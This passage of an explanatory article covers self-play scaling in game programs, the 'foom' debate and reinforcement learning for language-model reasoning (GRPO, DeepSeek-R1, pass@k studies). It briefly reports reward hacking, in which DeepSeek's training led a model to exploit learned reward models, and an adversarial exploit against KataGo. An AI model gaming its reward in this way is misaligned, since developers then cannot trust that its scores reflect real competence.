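Because rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a run on fixed hardware improves fastest at the start. If it gains 500 points between hour 1 and hour 10, it takes until hour 100 to gain the next 500. A steep early learning curve therefore gives no reason to expect the same pace later. Jones had also wondered whether ratings would jump when a network learned some key idea. They rose smoothly, though he notes that this could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

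Using more computing to train a larger network doesn't always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained programs to play checkers and Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. In both games the board empties towards the end, so the same few endings come up often in training. In Oware, the large networks became better at judging these endings and worse at judging openings, which matter more because a search can solve most endings without much guidance. Neumann and Gros think this is probably why the larger networks played worse.

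Better methods can also reduce the computation needed to reach a given strength. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu described in 2019, learns from self-play as AlphaZero does. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, which had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Wu estimated that KataGo needed about 50 times less computation. Much of the reduction came from general changes to the search and the network, but some came from adding back knowledge of Go, for example by giving the network information about ladders and training it to predict who would own each point of the board at the end.

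A fiftyfold saving would correspond to about 370 points if Go had the same slope as Connect Four, and about 850 if it had the same slope as Hex. Nobody has shown that either slope applies to Go. Still, both figures exceed AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master, so refinements within self-play may have mattered as much as dropping human games.

### Where self-play alone fell short

Chess and Go are unusually well suited to a program that starts with random moves, because every game ends with a result and both players see the whole board. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II, began with human replays instead. A StarCraft player has to build an economy and an army over thousands of actions, and random actions will hardly ever produce either. Oriol Vinyals and his colleagues reported in 2019 that the network trained on replays alone was better than 84% of ranked human players.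 Reinforcement learning against a league of other agents then raised it above 99.8% of them. This second stage still penalised the program for straying too far from the human-like policy it had started with.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and nobody gets far without some cooperation. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and his colleagues at Facebook trained an agent from scratch for the version in which players can't exchange messages. It became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, it learned a style of play that didn't fit with that of agents trained on human games, and it did poorly when playing among them.

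In theory, the contrast arises because in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy at least draws on average against any opponent. A program can look for such a strategy by playing itself, without data on how people play. With seven players there is no such guarantee. Several conventions can each work well among players who share them, and self-play may settle on one that no human uses.

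Even in Go, the ratings don't reflect one weakness. As Jones points out, the Elo system assumes transitivity: if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. Its most effective attack led KataGo to form a ring of stones, and KataGo didn't recognise that the stones were in danger until it was too late to save them. Strong human players learned to use the same attack without a computer's help.

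KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and his colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary.

A program that practises only against itself is unlikely to learn about a mistake that its opponent can't exploit. A rating of 5,185 therefore measures how well a program does against the players in its rating pool, and is much weaker evidence of how thoroughly it has mastered the game.

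### What AlphaGo Zero implied about the speed of AI progress

AlphaGo Zero revived an old argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had debated whether an AI system could go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson thought that capable systems would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies, so no single project would pull far ahead. Yudkowsky expected improvements in architecture to matter much more.

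Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program was stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had built it from simple parts. Within two years, Go programs had gone from posing no serious challenge to professionals to being strongly superhuman. Since no program had redesigned itself along the way, he concluded that such rapid gains don't require self-improvement.

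Hanson replied that a single innovation sometimes greatly improves one product, but that this is rare and most progress comes from many small innovations. He thought one capable program built around one simple method was weak evidence about how complex a broadly capable system has to be.

DeepMind's measurements support Yudkowsky on architecture, since two changes to the network's design raised its Go rating by about 1,200 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero also needed no human knowledge of Go beyond the rules, which counts against the idea that such knowledge protects a field from rapid gains. Yudkowsky's harsher claim that "our accumulated skills are crap" has less support. AlphaGo Master used those skills and still beat the best professionals, and KataGo learned faster with some knowledge of Go built in.

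Part of the record also fits Hanson's view that progress comes by accumulation. The rating rose by 2,041 points between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero, in steps of 595, 1,119 and 327, and each step combined several changes. Residual networks, among the most valuable of these changes, came from image recognition. DeepMind's lead also did not last. Less than two years after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Wu could train a superhuman program on a few dozen GPUs. The method's quick spread supports Yudkowsky's view too, since it was partly due to the method's simplicity, which he had pointed out.

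Yudkowsky's comparison of three days with centuries needs to account for the searches AlphaGo Zero ran in parallel. It played its matches on the four TPUs he mentions at the start of his essay, but its training ran around 1,500 searches at any moment, which fitted twelve years of calculation into three days. Silver and colleagues describe human Go knowledge as the product of "millions of games played over thousands of years". By that rough count, AlphaGo Zero did not need much less play than humanity did.

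In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, each further rating gain of the same size required a constant multiple of the computing already used. Ratings did not accelerate, even though a better network improves the search that trains it.

Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system. He expected his opponents to fall back on the claim that even a very fast learner can only pick up many facts about the real world slowly, and he proposed to watch for evidence against it. StarCraft and Diplomacy give that claim some support. AlphaStar relied on human replays to get started, and a Diplomacy player has to know how other people play, which a program cannot work out from the rules.

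## How reinforcement learning teaches language models to reason

A mathematics problem with a known answer gives a language model feedback almost as exact as a finished game gives AlphaZero. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), developers collect problems whose answers a verifier can check, let the model write solutions, and make the solutions that reach the right answer more probable. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models that learned this way.

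### One problem and eight attempts

Suppose the problem asks for the remainder when 3<sup>100</sup> is divided by 7. The powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then start again, so the hundredth leaves 4. Training on this problem goes as follows:

1. The dataset supplies the question and the answer, 4. The model receives only the question.
2. The model writes several solutions, say eight. Each consists of a chain of thought and a final answer. The model draws every token at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ.
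3. The verifier extracts each final answer and compares it with 4.
4. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
5. Training adjusts the parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. In one solution it may find the cycle and count through it correctly, while in another it miscounts and answers 5.

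For the last step, many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It gives each attempt an *advantage*, which measures how much better the attempt did than the others at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's reward, *μ* is the group's mean reward, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.

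| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a larger effect than a routine one. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in any mistakes the model made before it reached the right answer.

The update itself makes this quantity large, averaged over the attempts:

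$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The ratio *ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, so it starts at 1. Raising the ratio for a correct attempt increases the first term, but only until the ratio reaches 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, there is no gain from making the attempt more than 20% more probable in one round, which keeps a few lucky answers from changing the model too much. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty.

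AlphaZero trains its network to predict the result of a game. PPO, an older algorithm for language models, similarly trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the reward from a partial answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that using this second network takes a lot of computation, and that predicting the reward is difficult for long chains of thought because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO instead compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

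### Problems with no correct attempt

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them even though they used computing power. The same happens when all eight succeed.

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time, and all sixteen in a larger group will fail 85% of the time. Learning is therefore slow on the problems from which the model would learn most, and it speeds up once the model starts to succeed.

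*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. The starting model's pre-training data included Q code, but the model solved none of the test problems. During training, the reward grew with the share of tests a program passed, so partly correct programs received some reward. After ordinary GRPO, 89.1% of the model's programs were valid Q, up from 3.1%, but only 5.0% solved the problem. The researchers then repeated the training with two solved examples placed before half the prompts at first, and gradually reduced that share to zero. This model solved 26.3% of the test problems with no examples in its prompts.

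Chen and colleagues help the model without using outside solutions. They train a copy of the model to break a hard question into easier ones, and reward the copy when another model, given those sub-questions, solves the original at least once. They then use the sub-questions as hints when training the model on questions it mostly fails.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI presented the first public reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company said it had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively through large-scale reinforcement learning. It also published curves showing that o1's scores rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computing power used while answering. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

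OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the amount of computing. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. Outsiders could tell that the method worked but could not check which parts of it mattered.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a detailed account along with two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports.

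R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning began. In a short prompt, DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer, each between markers. The reward was an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for using the markers. To judge accuracy, DeepSeek used simple rules to compare mathematical answers with the known ones, and test cases to check programs. Guo and colleagues avoided trained reward models at this stage because a model can learn to exploit their errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

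In each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

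The model might have seen some of the 2024 AIME problems, since they were public before the training. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after the training data was collected. The finished R1 solved 75% of it, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. Memorised problems therefore can't explain most of the gain.

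R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training, although the reward had no term for length. Part of the growth came because the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies another possible cause. The usual form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length. If a wrong answer of 500 tokens and one of 5,000 have the same negative advantage, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty, which favours long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy did not fall. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* omits the division by length, so it is unclear how much this affected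 R1-Zero.

The best-known result is R1-Zero's self-correction. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and then went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues counted ten words they associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The total is a rough measure because the list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in writing without self-correction.

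### Why DeepSeek-R1 added examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought. Neither problem reduced its reward. The model also followed formatting instructions poorly, and scored below its base model on a test of this.

For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. They collected R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the researchers added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced the model's coding performance.

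DeepSeek then built a set of about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning solutions that the partly trained model had written and a checker had accepted. The rest covered writing, translation and other tasks. A final stage of reinforcement learning combined correctness rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

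| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | Following format instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | Thousands of rewritten examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | About 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
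| R1 | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

Guo and colleagues attribute Dev1's lower AIME score to the small number of examples. But according to the paper's appendix, both rounds of imitation started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not R1-Zero, and that base model scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, instead describes the second round as a continuation of Dev2.) Copying a few thousand cleaned-up solutions took the model most of the way to R1-Zero's level, and copying 800,000 examples took it all the way. Reinforcement learning had to find these solutions first, but another model could then learn the skill by imitation.

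The table only weakly supports another claim in the paper, that human examples may keep a model from finding better ways to reason. R1-Zero beat Dev2 on AIME but did worse in programming contests. The two models also differed in how long they trained and whether they had the language reward.

### What "zero" means here

Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learns from its own attempts, receives rewards determined by rules, and doesn't copy human demonstrations during reinforcement learning, but its training loop works differently.

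During training, R1-Zero writes a solution from start to finish and gets a reward at the end, without a tree search like AlphaZero's. DeepSeek's researchers reported in the first version of their paper that they had tried Monte Carlo tree search without success. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and they could not train a good enough value network to guide the search.

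Some search happens inside the chain of thought, when the model tries an approach, checks it and backtracks. R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens on problems from 2024 competitions, with fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It learned when to search further, unlike AlphaZero, whose designers programmed its search.

R1-Zero also has no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so games stay close and their results remain informative. A set of mathematics problems does not get harder as the model improves. Once the model solves a problem on every attempt, it stops learning from that problem. The number of such problems grows as the model improves, and developers then have to find harder ones.

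The largest difference between AlphaZero and R1-Zero is their starting point. AlphaZero could start from random moves, but a random string of tokens will almost never solve an AIME problem. R1-Zero could learn because its base model already solved these problems on 15.6% of attempts. At that success rate, sixteen attempts at a problem all fail only about 7% of the time.

The base model had that success because it was pre-trained on text written by humans and, in part, by other AI systems. Guo and colleagues say its training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. They did not add these answers deliberately. The "Zero" in R1-Zero means that DeepSeek skipped the stage of imitating solved examples before reinforcement learning, whereas in AlphaZero it means that the program saw no human games.

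### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

The base model might also have learned to check its work from the reasoning in its training data. Liu and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions. Some of its solutions already contained phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", as did solutions from nearly all the other base models they tried. R1-Zero's solutions included this kind of reflection more often, but the answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

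*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested the ability more directly by giving partly pre-trained models a faulty line of reasoning followed by "Wait," and checking whether they could still reach the right answer. It found such corrections consistently during pre-training. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version trained to imitate R1's outputs. It found that the base model also reflected without being prompted, but much less often.

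In other replications, reflection did grow during training. *SRPO* (2025) reports a gradual increase in self-correction and backtracking, again measured by counting words such as "but" and "maybe". *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the method to a range of base models and found that they developed in distinct ways. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication in which the model learned complex self-correction without using phrases like "aha moment".

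*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this variety by tracing the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 runs of reinforcement learning from base models that rarely used the word, accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of training, the word went from 0.04 to about 4 uses per thousand tokens during a late part of pre-training that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to 13.

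Large gains in accuracy therefore don't require the word, and a rise in its use may only be an amplified habit from the training data. Reflection without these words is harder to count. Kou and colleagues found that using language models to judge reflection could even reverse the trends that human annotators saw.

The gains in accuracy are also hard to interpret, because a base model's score depends heavily on how researchers phrase the request. When Kou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 16.9% to 76.0%. Liu and colleagues tested the same base model on the same problems and got 69.0% with no template around the question, but 0.0% with the template from R1-Zero. The two teams used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but much of the 59-point rise may have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

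A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model used the reasoning it wrote. In the remainder problem, guessing at random among the six possible remainders would earn the full reward one time in six. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure how much the written reasoning mattered to the answer, they cut it short at many points and checked how much the answer changed. For 19 kinds of puzzle, the reasoning mattered less after training than before. For the puzzles where it ended up mattering least, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

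The written reasoning did become more important on the puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Long competition problems are probably more like those puzzles, since a model can't easily solve them in one step. Yu and colleagues also found that the reasoning mattered more when the model imitated a few good examples before reinforcement learning.

### Training with tools in software environments

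DeepSeek-R1 learned mostly from problems it could answer in a single piece of text. It could not use a search engine or a calculator. Its gains were much smaller in practical programming than in mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it fixed 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long.

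AI labs have since extended the method to tasks with many steps. To fix a bug, for example, the model reads files, runs a command, sees the output, edits the code and runs it again. The whole sequence counts as one attempt, and hidden tests determine its reward. GRPO can compare a group of these attempts just as it compares solutions to a mathematics problem. But each attempt takes longer, and the single reward at the end applies to dozens of actions.

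OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools. A month later, OpenAI described training a version of o3 on real coding tasks in various environments, so that the model would keep running tests until they passed. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported training its V3.2 model in more than 1,800 artificial environments with 85,000 tasks.

In January 2026, Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, said it had used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 to divide a task among up to 100 copies of itself working in parallel. In February, its competitor MiniMax said it had trained M2.5 in hundreds of thousands of environments modelled on real work. Developers now have to build the computer systems in which the model acts, as well as write problems and answers.

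## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% without showing it any worked solutions. Training may have made the model more reliable on problems that its base model could already solve occasionally, if that was true of most of them, or it may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

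If reinforcement learning only makes abilities from pre-training more reliable, its gains end once the model does consistently what the base model did occasionally, and further progress requires a better base model. If it adds new abilities, each one can help the model learn the next, as happened with AlphaZero, and progress can continue until problems or computing power run out.

### Counting success over many attempts

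To tell the two apart, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose the base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98<sup>256</sup>, or about 0.6%, so pass@256 is 99.4%. If training raises the success rate to 90%, pass@1 rises by 88 points and pass@256 by less than one.

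| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 23% |
| 2% | 2% | 15% | 48% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

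In practice researchers don't know *p*. They draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

There are 252 ways to pick five of ten attempts. If two of the ten are correct, 56 of these picks contain only wrong attempts, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. The estimate is less precise when *n* equals *k*, because each problem then scores either 0 or 1, and one lucky attempt is enough to score 1.

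### The curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for models trained on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The mathematics models were mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers had already trained and released most of the reinforcement-learning versions. Each model made up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem.

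With one attempt, the trained models scored higher, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed both scores on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training:

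| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in coverage. By step 450, coverage had fallen by a net of about 43 problems.

Base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

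Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits the reasoning ability of models trained with current methods. Their results are slightly more mixed. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). But the base model's score was already so high that the test had almost no room to show new abilities.

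A model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts. The network could therefore learn more than it had through reinforcement learning. R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, though from a much larger base model, so some of the imitating model's new abilities may have come from R1's reinforcement learning.

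Even if reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model can solve, these runs were far from that limit. After 150 training steps, the model solved 25% of the problems in one attempt, while its base model solved 69% within 256 attempts. The gap stayed above 40 percentage points with all six algorithms. A method that closed it would greatly improve single-attempt accuracy without solving any problems the base model couldn't already solve within 256 attempts.

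### What one success in a thousand shows

High scores at large *k* can come from luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, but in 1,024 attempts it would have a 64% chance of picking the right answer at least once.

Yue and colleagues checked for this problem in three ways. They removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves looked similar on the 18 that remained. For the hardest of these, they read every solution that had reached the right answer. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for five of six problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the trained model had one for four of six. The strongest check is on programming problems, where a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests, and the curves crossed there too.

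It is hard to decide what counts as a valid solution. One of the base model's solutions, printed as correct, asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model eventually sets up the right equation, but then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so although the model used the right method, it reached the right answer, 73, partly by accident.

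A run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 1.2% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and at that rate it would almost certainly succeed within 1,024 attempts. A claim that reinforcement learning has taken a model beyond its base model therefore applies only to the number of attempts tested.

A rare correct answer is useful only if the user can identify it. If a base model produces one valid proof in a thousand attempts, a mathematician with enough computing power could generate that many and use a proof checker to find the valid one. Someone asking for medical advice has no such checker, so an ability that appears once in a thousand answers is useless to them.

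Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 2% of the time. It would complete the task about once in 10<sup>17</sup> attempts, so no feasible number of attempts would reveal the ability. If training raised its success rate to 90% per step, it would complete the task 35% of the time. Training that only "sharpened" the model on single steps would then seem to have added a new ability on the whole task. Pass@k on short problems can't measure this kind of gain, although it may matter most for an agent that has to take dozens of actions in a row.

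### Longer training and targeted help

In the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, published in May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They used a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep its answers varied, they penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

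Accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 15 points in mathematics and about 55 points on logic puzzles. The NVIDIA team also reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. These newly solved problems were most common where the starting model had been weak.

A later outside test gives less support to that claim. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models, including a second version of ProRL, with their starting models, all of which already wrote long chains of thought. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts: *finishing* (answering before reaching the length limit), *reliability* (getting a larger share of finished answers right) and *reach* (solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight of its finished attempts, minus the reverse).

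On physics problems, ProRL's whole gain at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens came from learning to finish its solutions within that limit. Across the models in the study, giving the starting model more tokens often had the same effect. On problems where the trained models were ahead at 4,000 tokens, with 68% correct against 44%, the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of problems. That is low for such a generous definition, since a model that can solve a problem 2% of the time will still fail all eight attempts about 85% of the time. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of them held up after further attempts or a reading of the solutions. Eighteen of the 20 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all had trained mainly on mathematics, so the physics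 results are weak evidence of what training on physics would do.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the range of problems a model could solve. A model gets no learning signal from problems it always fails, so they added help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts, up to 256, the model needed to solve each training problem. They then picked 20 to 43 problems near the limit of its ability, trained it to imitate the teacher's solutions, and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

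After the curriculum, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 problems unsolved. The trained models solved 226 of these but no longer solved 38 that the base models had solved.

Two features of the study make the result hard to interpret. The teacher's solutions bring in outside knowledge, and Cai and colleagues did not test the imitation or the curriculum separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Some starting scores also look far too low. They list DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B at 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt, while DeepSeek reported 86% for the same model. A short length limit or an unfamiliar answer format could explain the gap. If so, part of the improvement came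 from the model learning to finish its answers or format them correctly.

The results also vary by model. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on all three tests and beat the curriculum on two.

### Experiments with known pre-training data

Nobody knows exactly what a commercial base model was trained on, so it is hard to say whether a skill is new to it. Some researchers therefore pre-train small models on artificial data they control completely.

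In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on generated arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

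On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found for mathematics. On longer problems it could raise pass@128 too, by up to 42 points. For this gain, the training problems had to be somewhat harder than those in pre-training, but still ones the base model could sometimes solve. Problems with 11 to 14 operations met both conditions, and training on them helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

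Reinforcement learning could also transfer a skill to a new setting, for example from word problems about animals in a zoo to ones about teachers in a school, provided the base model had seen a little of the new setting. The skill did not transfer when simple examples from that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but at 1% it transferred even to the longest problems.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied what a model learns when it goes beyond its base model. They pre-trained a model to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time using fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step on the harder problems.

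The pre-trained model solved only 17.5% of 80 such problems in 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it solved them reliably within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine steps, replacing "bae" directly with "a", which no pre-training example had done. These shortcuts became common only after thousands of rounds of training, once the model had become better at single steps. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had discovered earlier, so skills built on one another in this small, fully observable case.

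When the model imitated only its own solutions that reached the correct answer, it improved faster at first but then stalled, because some of these solutions contained invalid steps and the model copied those too. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear mostly in failures.

Although the shortcuts were new, the pre-trained model might have solved some of the hard problems by longer methods, much as Yang's starting models did, if it had been allowed more than 256 tokens. In a check with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, the trained model again found valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that the original rarely found in 1,024. It also applied them to a type of problem for which training had never required them.

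### Gains from random rewards

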